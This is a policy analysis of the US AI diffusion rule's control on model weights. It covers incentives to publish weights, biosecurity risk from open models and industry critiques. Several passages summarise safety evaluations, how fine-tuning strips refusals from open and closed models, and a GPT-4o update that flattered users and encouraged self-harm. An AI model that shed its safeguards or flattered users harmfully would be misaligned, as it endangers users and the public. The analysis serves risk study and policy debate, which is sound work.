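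BIS could have avoided this by calculating N with the methods available in January 2025. N would then have grown as open models became more capable, and closed models like Grok 4 might have been freed from the controls. But a closed developer using newer methods could have trained a far better model within the higher limit and exported it freely, even though no open model was nearly as capable. Comparing capability directly, as the preamble described, would have avoided both errors but would have required testing every closed model.

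## Did the design reward releasing weights?

The diffusion rule gave some developers a reason to publish their models' weights, because published weights were immediately exempt from the licence requirement. For most developers, this incentive would have been weak. The leading closed developers could already serve nearly all their customers without applying for licences, and they would have lost far more by giving their models away than they gained from the exemption. The incentive was strongest for trailing developers with very large training runs and for companies based outside the listed destinations.

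### Licensing cost and the value of secrecy

A developer deciding whether to publish could have compared two amounts. The value of secrecy is the extra profit it would earn by keeping the weights private if no licence requirement existed. The licensing cost is the profit it loses to the requirement while the weights stay private, through refused sales, delays, paperwork and extra security. Under the rule:

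publishing pays if licensing cost > value of secrecy

A successful developer has a lot to gain from keeping its weights secret. Once they are public, any hosting company can offer the same model at a lower price. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* notes that, other things being equal, a closed model earns more in the short run because the developer can charge other companies for using it. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* adds that providers have a strong incentive to invest in closed models because they fully control them.

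The table applies the comparison to five invented developers, each with a closed model above the effective threshold. The figures are yearly profits in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Profit if closed, without licensing | Profit if open | Value of secrecy | Licensing cost | Best choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 200 | Stay closed |
| Trailing developer that sells copies abroad | 150 | 110 | 40 | 60 | Publish |
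| Trailing developer that sells remote access | 150 | 110 | 40 | 10 | Stay closed |
| Cloud company that gives models away to sell computing | 100 | 250 | −150 | 60 | Publish |
| Developer based outside the listed destinations | 300 | 180 | 120 | 170 | Publish |

Publishing its weights would have been more profitable for the market leader than keeping them closed only if licensing cost it at least $4 billion a year, or 80 percent of its profit from a closed model. Licensing was unlikely to cost nearly that much. License Exception AIA let the leader send weights to companies headquartered in listed destinations, and remote access let it serve customers almost everywhere else. It would have lost mainly customers headquartered outside those destinations that insisted on holding their own copy of the weights, such as a Brazilian bank with strict rules about its data.

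The two trailing developers differ only in how they sell. The one that sells copies to foreign companies loses $60 million to licensing, which is more than its secrecy is worth, so the rule would have led it to publish its weights. The cloud company would publish with or without the rule. The rule could therefore change a decision only where secrecy was worth something, but less than licensing would cost.

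Few developers were likely to be in that range, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations needed no licence, and developers that could afford larger training runs usually had valuable models to protect. xAI was a possible exception. Once anyone could download Kimi K2.5, xAI had less to gain from keeping the roughly equally capable Grok 4 secret, but it would still have needed licences under the rule. An efficient open model could thus have given a closed rival more reason to release its weights.

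### When someone else publishes

A closed developer could also gain from another company's open release. If that release raised the threshold above the training compute of the developer's own model, the developer no longer needed licences for that model and could still keep its weights closed.

Suppose four companies each have a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and licensing costs each of them $60 million a year. One of them could publish a better model that would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match, but it would lose $100 million by giving up secrecy. Publishing would save the four companies $240 million in licensing costs, but the publisher's share of that would be only $60 million. It would do better to stay closed and hope that one of the others published, which economists call a free-rider problem.

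The three rivals would also gain less than $60 million each. Their models would no longer need an export licence, but a better model would become free to download at the same time, so foreign customers would pay for theirs only if they offered something extra, such as lower running costs or skill in a particular field. Avoiding some licence applications therefore gave a closed developer little reason to hope for a strong open competitor.

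### Publishing the base and keeping the finished model

Under the derived-model allowance, a developer could have avoided the controls without giving away its finished model, by publishing an early version and keeping the finished one private.

Suppose a company publishes a base model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, and this raises N to the same figure. The company can then add up to 10^26 operations of private reinforcement learning and export the finished model without a licence.

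The company would release the base model but keep the product secret. That could be a good trade if customers mostly pay for what post-training adds, as with Cursor's Composer models, though rivals could post-train the same base. Even so, this route would have reduced what a company had to give up to escape the controls, and BIS did not mention it in the preamble.

### Foreign companies and governments

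Companies based outside the listed destinations had more to gain from publishing their weights. If they trained on advanced American chips, the foreign direct product rule brought their weights under US jurisdiction. License Exception AIA let them send copies to American or French companies, but not to companies headquartered in their own region. Unless it published its weights, a developer in Abu Dhabi would have needed a US licence to give them to a customer in Riyadh, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

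Such a developer could plausibly have trained a large enough model. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), the rule limited most countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with higher limits for companies that met security conditions. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a company with access to its country's whole allocation could have reached the base threshold of 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

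A foreign government could also have loosened the US controls by having a national company publish the weights of a very strong model. It would normally have gained little, since the American models this exempted would be weaker than the one it had published. But if an American developer had unusually efficient secret methods, the release could have exempted its model even if that model was much more capable than the foreign one. The developer could then have stored the weights abroad without meeting the security guidelines in License Exception AIA, which would have made them easier to steal. This is far-fetched as a deliberate plan, but an ordinary commercial release could have had the same effect by accident.

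### The gap between private sharing and publication

The rule could require a licence to send weights to one recipient but not to publish them for everyone. Suppose an American company has a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations while N is below 10^26. To send the weights to one Brazilian hospital group, it needs a licence, and BIS presumes denial. If it posts the weights on a public website instead, anyone can download them without a licence, including the hospital group and the terrorist organisations that BIS was worried about.

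BIS's argument about diversion explains why it did not control copies of a published file, because nobody needs to steal a file that is free to download. But it does not explain why BIS should regulate a single private transfer yet leave the decision to publish the file to the developer.

The gap would have mattered most to developers that cared little about profit. A non-profit laboratory might want to give its weights to 20 foreign universities for safety testing before deciding whether to release them. It would need licences for the universities outside the listed destinations, unless remote access was enough for their tests. It would need no licences if it published the weights immediately, so the rule made limited sharing for safety tests harder than publication, even though publication cannot be reversed.

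The White House again treated open and closed models differently in 2026, when it left open models out of its risk review. That review is voluntary, as Tech Brew noted, so the incentive to release weights is weaker, though a developer can still avoid the review by releasing them. Tech Policy Press argued that developers should have to reduce the risks of their models regardless of "a separate business decision" to release the weights.

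### Analysts on the incentive

Few analysts discussed the incentive to publish weights. Harithas (2025) gave the clearest account, writing in *The AI Diffusion Framework* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the rule might encourage "open-source migration as an escape hatch". Harithas was mainly concerned with countries outside the listed destinations, whose developers could come under US jurisdiction through their chips. If those countries turned to open models, China, as the most prolific contributor, could lead an alternative to American AI.

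Others noted the mechanism but did not ask how developers would respond to it. The Carnegie Endowment observed that the thresholds would rise automatically as open models advanced. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, criticised the different treatment of open and closed weights as a "glaring and counterproductive imbalance". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, supported the rule in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* but proposed changing how it defined controlled models in relation to open ones.

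There is a good case that the incentive from the moving threshold was unimportant. Under Note 2, BIS relaxed controls only after someone had made an equally capable model available to everyone, so the threshold followed availability. This argument doesn't apply to the separate exemption for published weights, because a developer that published to avoid licensing would have released the model because of the rule.

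A second argument is that developers already had much larger reasons to release weights. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security made a version of it in the podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). Asked whether the rule would stifle Chinese open models, she expected little effect because China was "already incentivized" to do as much as it could with open source. If she was right, US licensing would have added little to that incentive.

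Later events fit Egan's view better than Harithas's. Chinese companies came to lead in open models while BIS was not enforcing the rule, so they must have had enough other reasons to release weights. Harithas may still have been right about countries such as the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia, whose developers never faced the licence requirement.

### Why developers opened or closed their models

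The rule cannot have caused the releases of 2025 and 2026, except perhaps those in its first four months. Companies never had to comply with it, so a developer could only have acted in anticipation of it, between January and May 2025. DeepSeek published R1 in that period, but it had already published V3 in December 2024, before the rule was issued.

Even if fully enforced, the rule would have given the best-known open developers little reason to release their weights. Their models were probably all below the base threshold, so Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI could have kept the weights private and still exported them without a licence.

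The reasons that companies and outsiders have given for releasing weights are mostly commercial. According to the R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented open models as a way to speed up development, work with many cloud platforms and let users customise the models. Commey (2026) noted in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Meta also said developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own infrastructure for about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta acknowledged that it would benefit too from a widely used family of models.

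Meta then moved away from releasing its best models openly. In 2025 it delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. Its next flagship, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta promised to open it but had not done so by September 2026, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026). Safety may have been a real motive, but a company that hopes to charge for its best models also has a commercial reason to cite safety.

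OpenAI moved partly in the other direction. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and two days later it released the closed GPT-5. AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI approved the open release partly because gpt-oss was behind the closed frontier, including GPT-5. That fits the idea that secrecy has value, since a company loses less by publishing a model when it sells a better one. OpenAI also tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone fine-tuned it for harmful purposes.

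The best explanation of why DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights comes from outside the companies. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes several strategies that Chinese developers hope will turn the adoption of open models into business, though it considers their long-term viability uncertain. It also says that government support has played a substantial role. In its 2025 action plan on AI governance, the Chinese government called for cross-border open-source communities, and Commey treats R1 and Kimi K3 as industrial examples of that policy.

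Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights but kept some commercial advantage. It sold access to the model for 11 days before releasing the weights, and it recommends at least 64 AI chips for running them, so many customers will find it easier to pay Moonshot or another host. RedMonk found that K3 came with a more restrictive licence than K2, while Alibaba had loosened its licensing. Such licence restrictions could have put a model's "published" status in doubt under the rule, so a developer seeking the exemption would have had reason to avoid them.

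Many companies also gain when others publish model weights. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They argued that open models expand access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they use (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories included Nvidia and Dell, which sell hardware for running such models. OpenAI and Google joined within a day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Both keep their strongest models closed, and signing did not commit them to publishing anything.

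### Whom does withholding delay?

Whether an incentive to publish is good depends on the effects of publishing. Commey built a mathematical model of that question. In it, a laboratory has a finished AI model that people could use for attack or defence. The laboratory can keep control of access, give selected defenders early access and publish later, publish with safeguards, or publish with almost none.

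The results depend on three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, defenders, and opportunistic attackers. If the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries can look for a substitute, perhaps by stealing weights, distilling another model or downloading a foreign one. Defenders can look for substitutes too. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Commey assumes that safeguards on open weights stop some opportunistic attackers but no sophisticated adversaries, who can remove them.

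Under restriction, adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance per year of finding a substitute. If the rate is λ, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of having a substitute after t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, 61 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would raise both figures to 100 percent, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers would gain the most, because they would otherwise have had almost no access.

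The main result is that withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. That alone does not make release the better policy, since release may also lead to more opportunistic misuse and cannot be reversed. In a simplified version of the model, the advantage of release over controlled access is:

A + B × λ ÷ (λ + ρ)

Here λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and ρ is the discount rate, which gives later effects less weight. A is the advantage of release if adversaries would never find a substitute, and B is the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If A is −0.6B and ρ is 0.35, Commey's baseline, the two policies are equal when λ is 0.525, an average wait of 1.9 years for a substitute. Release is better if the average wait is shorter than that. For other values of A and B, one policy may be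 better at every λ.

Commey also compared all four policies using a more complicated formula for harm. Under the baseline assumptions, the best choice was to give selected defenders access for 1.72 years and then publish with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards right away was best in 43.6 percent, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access was best almost as often as publishing with safeguards (32.3 against 33.4 percent). Commey chose the assumptions for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages don't measure how likely each policy is to be best.

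If rivals publish their weights anyway, adversaries find substitutes faster and withholding weights achieves less. Once an adversary has an adequate substitute, the remaining reasons to withhold are to prevent opportunistic misuse and irreversible harms. BIS used similar reasoning when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

However, a rival's open release also reaches defenders and opportunistic attackers, and Commey's model leaves out events that give several groups access at once. If everyone can already download an equally good model, neither withholding nor publishing another one benefits many people.

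The diffusion rule would have made it harder to give some defenders early access to weights than to publish them. A defender headquartered outside the listed destinations would have needed a licence to receive the weights before publication, but not to download them afterwards. Early access also has to last long enough to be useful. With Commey's baseline figures, a defender given a one-year head start has about a 70 percent chance of putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. With 11 days, the gap between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, the chance is about 7 percent.

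Commey points out that a developer's interests can lead it to withhold too much or publish too much. It may keep a model closed to protect subscription revenue, even when defenders would benefit more from release than attackers would. It may also publish a model to undercut a competitor, while other people are harmed by misuse. The exemption for published weights pushed developers towards publication in both cases. It would have had the most influence on trailing developers, which also have the most to gain from undercutting a competitor.

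## Does exempting published weights leave the weapons risk uncontrolled?

The exemption left the risk legally uncontrolled, because 4E091 would not have applied to a published model's weights, however dangerous the model became, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote another rule. The practical effect is less certain. Developers who tested new open models in 2025 and 2026 found that they gave little help with weapons beyond what earlier open models already gave. But the tests were indirect, and the earlier models used for comparison got stronger over time. BIS's premise about closed models does not always hold, because a closed model that is weaker overall than the best open one can be stronger in biology or chemistry.

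Ending the exemption would not have brought the open models of 2026 under control either, because none of them is known to have passed the base threshold of 10^26 training operations. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an American open model that uses 23.4 billion weights per token. Its pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips would add about 10^25, assuming 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. Even if these newer chips ran four times as fast, the total would be under half the base threshold. Yet Beam scored 61 percent on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, against a reference score of 31 percent for human experts.

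### The case against unlimited publication

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argued that open models are hard to manage because people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. They noted that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month.

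The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 led the company to disable its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for every customer in the world because, Khawam reported, it could not check each user's nationality in real time. A company that had published the same weights could only have taken down its download page. Hosting sites can also remove a model, which deters many casual misusers, but motivated people can still find other copies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

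The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations, which it would not have seen if the scientists had run an open model on their own computers. The cases show that monitoring can find worrying work, but not that any of the scientists meant harm.

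People have already misused open models in other fields. Casper and colleagues noted that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that thousands of open text models are circulating with safeguards their makers deliberately disabled. This is good evidence that some users will modify a model for harmful purposes, but weaker evidence of a weapons risk, because weapons also require materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

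*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concluded that developers should set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. A published model reaches careful and malicious users at the same time. Most people lack the skill to remove its safeguards, but one professional team can remove them and republish the model for everyone else. The framework calls for suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line, such as posing a serious biological danger, regardless of what other models can already do.

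BIS did the opposite. It controlled closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations but no open models, whatever their training compute. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in China, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so the argument for a stricter standard comes partly from a leading open developer.

How much the exemption matters depends on how much each new open model adds to the weapons risk. The usual defense of the exemption is that controlling what is already public achieves nothing, but a developer about to publish a model more dangerous than all its predecessors still controls that model's weights.

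### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and it kept the altered models private.

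OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company considered two questions in its release decision. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model's capability to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

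The extra training removed nearly all refusals without damaging the model's general ability. In biology, the altered model scored one point higher on a test of practical knowledge than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. It did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1. Its hacking skills hardly improved, and it failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

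The tests also found that on most biology measures, another open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on one test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model, and that DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 performed comparably.

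This is the best public evidence for the view that a particular open release added little risk. It has limits, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledged. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for weapons work, and the specialist training data was fairly small. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring because by July 2025 OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. OpenAI did all this voluntarily, and the diffusion rule would have exempted gpt-oss regardless of whether it was tested or what the tests found.

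### A trial with twenty novices

Researchers use uplift trials to study whether a model would help people carry out a task, which knowledge tests cannot show. Reflection ran a small uplift trial before releasing Beam in November 2026. It recruited 20 people without scientific training and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. A specialist then scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

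Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The averages were 0.4 points for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The trial had no group working without AI, so it could compare the two models but could not measure how much either one helped. The high scorer is also hard to dismiss as an outlier, because the worry about publication is that a model with millions of users might help a few of them a great deal. If one user in a group of ten does well, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. However, a good score on paper falls far short of a working weapon, and Reflection's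 result fits the view that most novices would make no progress.

Closed developers have been more cautious about their own models. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of refusals in biology, evidence suggests that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons, though Anthropic does not think it reaches the level of helping experts create new ones. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a later Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on a general index. No public test has settled whether it is equally capable in biology, but if it is, anyone can now download a model of a kind that closed developers release only with extra protection.

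### Small steps without a ceiling

Reflection rated Beam's weapons risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially worsen the threat relative to comparable open models. Reflection was assessing marginal risk, as NTIA had in 2024. The weakness of that method is that the baseline changes as new open models are released. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, and Reflection compared Beam with a dozen later models, including gpt-oss and Kimi K3.

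Suppose officials consider a score of 70 on a weapons-related test dangerous, and the best open model scores 55. Five developers then publish models in turn, scoring 58, 61, 64, 67 and 70. Each model is three points better than the last, so each passes a check on marginal risk, but the fifth reaches the dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one.

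Small increases may have accumulated this way in open models' pathogen knowledge. All 13 open models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48.3 and 61 percent on the pathogen test, far above the human experts' reference score of 31 percent. Adding another model to that group changes little. These scores do not prove that open models have passed a danger point, because a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge is a poor guide to what someone could do in a laboratory. But they do show that a developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk without saying how high the total risk has become.

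The published-weights exemption was looser than a test of marginal risk, because BIS did not ask whether a new open model added risk beyond that of existing models. If the best open model scored 55 on a measure of capability, a new one would have been exempt whether it scored 58 or 90. BIS could have added an absolute limit, for instance by denying the exemption to any model that substantially helped novices with a biological weapon in a trial. Applying that limit would have required a larger and better trial than any developer has yet published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as work that researchers still have to do.

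### Which safeguards survive publication?

Many open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. Reflection gave 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse under the test's policy. Muse Glimmer refused the most, at 77.1 percent, followed by Beam at 64.6 percent and gpt-oss at 61.3 percent. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9 percent. Beam still answered 97.2 percent of the harmless biology questions, so its higher refusal rate did not make it much less useful.

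The US government found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave confident but wrong answers would have appeared as dangerous as one that gave real help. CAISI also left the built-in safeguards in place, and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on hacking, so it adds no evidence on biology.

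A more durable approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered versions, they removed text related to biological threats, discarding 8 to 10 percent of documents in the strictest version. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

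The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than the unfiltered one and did as well on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier kinds of safeguards. If the result holds for large models, developers could publish weights that are useful for most purposes and much harder to retrain to give weapons advice.

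There are reasons to doubt that. The retraining used only about 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training, and a well-funded attacker could use far more. Filtered models could also use dangerous information when given it, and no safeguard in the study withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a person who can find such information could read it without a model's help, which limits the added danger, but language models are especially good at explaining difficult text to novices.

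OpenAI had less success with filtering. It filtered harmful material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model performed similarly in biology to o4-mini, which had no such cut. Casper and colleagues suggested that the results depend on how developers filter, and that removing an entire technical field works better than removing a narrow topic. But removing a whole field of biology would also make a model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

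### Access for researchers and defenders

The benefits BIS saw in open models are real, particularly for safety research. Some of this research requires examining the weights directly, which a programming interface does not allow. Open weights also let outside teams attack a model with the same tools a criminal would use. Casper and colleagues noted that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues also published the models from their filtering experiments so that others could study them.

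Open models help defenders most in cybersecurity, where a hospital can run one on its own network to find software flaws and fix them before an attacker exploits them. Vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software updates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The argument that open models help defenders is therefore weaker for the weapons that worried BIS most.

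Research and defence also do not always require immediate publication. Z.ai first let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper on biological tasks for AI agents, suggests that the most hazardous skills could be left out of widely available models and kept for accredited researchers. The diffusion rule could make both these forms of limited sharing harder than publication.

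### Would restriction move the risk elsewhere?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative would displace risk instead of reducing it. Most countries lack the computing power to train advanced models. If they lost access to open ones, Gomes expects their companies and governments would depend more on foreign cloud providers, or turn to informal channels and suppliers outside Western regulation. People trying to prevent misuse would then see less of the activity.

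Gomes's evidence comes mainly from other kinds of restriction. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people get around restrictions when they want something badly enough. Neither case is about weapons, and an office worker who uses a forbidden chatbot poses a very different problem from a terrorist.

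The argument is stronger when applied to developers. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, and an American licence requirement could reach them only through the American chips they use, so it would affect American companies most. In Reflection's comparison, gpt-oss and Beam, both American, were among the three models that refused dangerous biology requests most often. A unilateral restriction might therefore mean that the open models available worldwide refuse such requests less often on average. How much that matters depends on whether attackers would have removed the safeguards anyway.

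Gomes also objects that fine-tuning can overcome the safeguards of closed models, since many companies let customers fine-tune them. Researchers overcame the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way for less than 20 cents. This is a good reason not to treat every closed model as safe, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the customer's data, test the result and close the account. No one can do this for a copy of an open model on a private computer. Gomes would prefer to build safeguards into the chips that train and run models. These would cover both open and closed models, but would do little about the many older chips already in use.

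### When equal averages hide a difference

BIS exempted weaker closed models on the premise that nobody would bother to steal one when a better model was free. For a weapons maker, the average over all subjects is beside the point. The premise holds only if, in every field that could help with a weapon:

closed model's ability ≤ ability of the best published model in that field

The best published model can differ from field to field, as Reflection's results show. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

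| Subject of the test | Kimi K3 | Beam | Best open model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 59.3 | 48.5 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology problems | 47.9 | 37.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Virology methods | 50.5 | 52.0 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 (Beam) |
| Chemistry relevant to weapons | 77.0 | 62.4 | 78.2 (GLM-5.3) |

On a simple average of the five tests, Kimi K3 leads Beam by 58.9 to 52.4. Its lead of about ten points in general biology disappears on the two tests closest to biological weapons. The pathogen test has only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about five points, and Beam's one-point lead there could easily be chance. The difference in chemistry is much too large to be chance. GLM-5.2 and Beam scored almost the same on pathogens, 60.7 and 61 percent, but GLM-5.2 scored 77.5 percent in chemistry, 15 points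 more than Beam.

If models can differ by 15 points in one dangerous field while matching in another, equal averages cannot guarantee equal danger. A closed model could match Kimi K3's average of 58.9 but score 75 percent on pathogens and correspondingly less elsewhere. Someone planning a biological attack would have a reason to steal it, because it would be at least 14 points ahead of every open model in the table on pathogens. Under Note 2, its developer could still have exported the weights freely, provided its training had taken fewer operations than N.

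The same table also limits the objection. Note 2 refers to the single most advanced published model, but an attacker can choose among all of them, using GLM-5.3 for chemistry and Beam or GLM-5.2 for pathogens. A closed model adds to what an attacker can do only if it beats the best open model in the relevant field. A capable attacker could also train an open model further, which in OpenAI's tests raised scores more in biology than in hacking. The closed models most likely to contradict BIS's premise are therefore those with a large advantage in one field.

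BIS could have dealt with such models by withholding the Note 2 exemption from any closed model that clearly outscored every published one on tests of biological, chemical or cyberattack skills. This would have required testing closed models before export, but developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already test their own models this way, so the extra cost to them would have been modest.

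## What did open-source and industry critics object to?

Most industry criticism of the diffusion rule was about its limits on chips. Critics of the weight control mainly objected that 10^26 operations was a poor measure of danger and that small developers would suffer. Critics of weight controls in general also argue that restrictions would hand the open-model market to China. Chinese open models have taken the lead, but the rule cannot have caused this, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted open models and never enforced the rule.

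### Chip makers and cloud companies

Oracle, which sells cloud computing, criticized the rule before BIS issued it. Glueck, an Oracle executive, predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) that the draft would cede most of the world's advanced AI deployments to China and could cause American companies to lose their lead in cloud computing. A few weeks later, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Glueck called the draft "wildly overbroad".

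Nvidia, whose chips the rule would have restricted, argued that Washington had previously been wise not to dictate how companies design and sell mainstream computers. Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret (Fortune, 2025).

Other companies wanted BIS to change the rule. Microsoft asked for more countries in the top tier, but also for more money to enforce the requirement that advanced chips go to secure data centres, Fortune reported. OpenAI likewise wanted to admit more countries, provided they committed to "democratic AI principles", according to another Fortune article. Google warned against "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, as Just Security, a law and national security publication, noted in its review of proposals for the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

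All of these complaints were about where companies could sell or install chips, so a version of the rule without 4E091 would have drawn the same ones.

### Comments on the weight control

The Bureau of Industry and Security received 67 comments on the rule. The commenters included a university professor, Anthropic and several policy institutes, and some supported the rule.

Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, objected to the weight control in a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and reposted the comment on the forum Hacker News. Kanan argued that more training does not automatically make a model dangerous, that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, and that developers were shifting to test-time compute, which the threshold did not count. Kanan wanted the government to regulate particular high-risk uses of AI instead, as the Food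 and Drug Administration does with medical software.

Later models such as Kimi K2.5 and Beam have supported much of this criticism, since they were highly capable despite being trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. However, they also suggest that the threshold was too high to cover some capable models, which is hardly a reason to drop controls. Kanan's alternative doesn't address BIS's main concern either, because a terrorist group with stolen weights wouldn't seek approval the way a hospital would for a diagnostic tool.

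In the forum discussion, Kanan also described the rule as a control on "releasing the weights" of large models, but it did not restrict public releases. When another reader feared that the rule would drive users of open models to Chinese ones, someone quoted BIS's statement that open weights needed no licence. BIS had also described the control as covering only "certain closed" weights in its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025).

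A comment published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the worldwide spread of American models is a resource, because to improve their models, developers need data on how people everywhere use them. This is a better argument against limits on remote access, which BIS did not impose. The weight control restricted the kind of sale that yields the least usage data, because a developer can see how customers use a model on the developer's servers but normally learns much less from a customer that runs a private copy.

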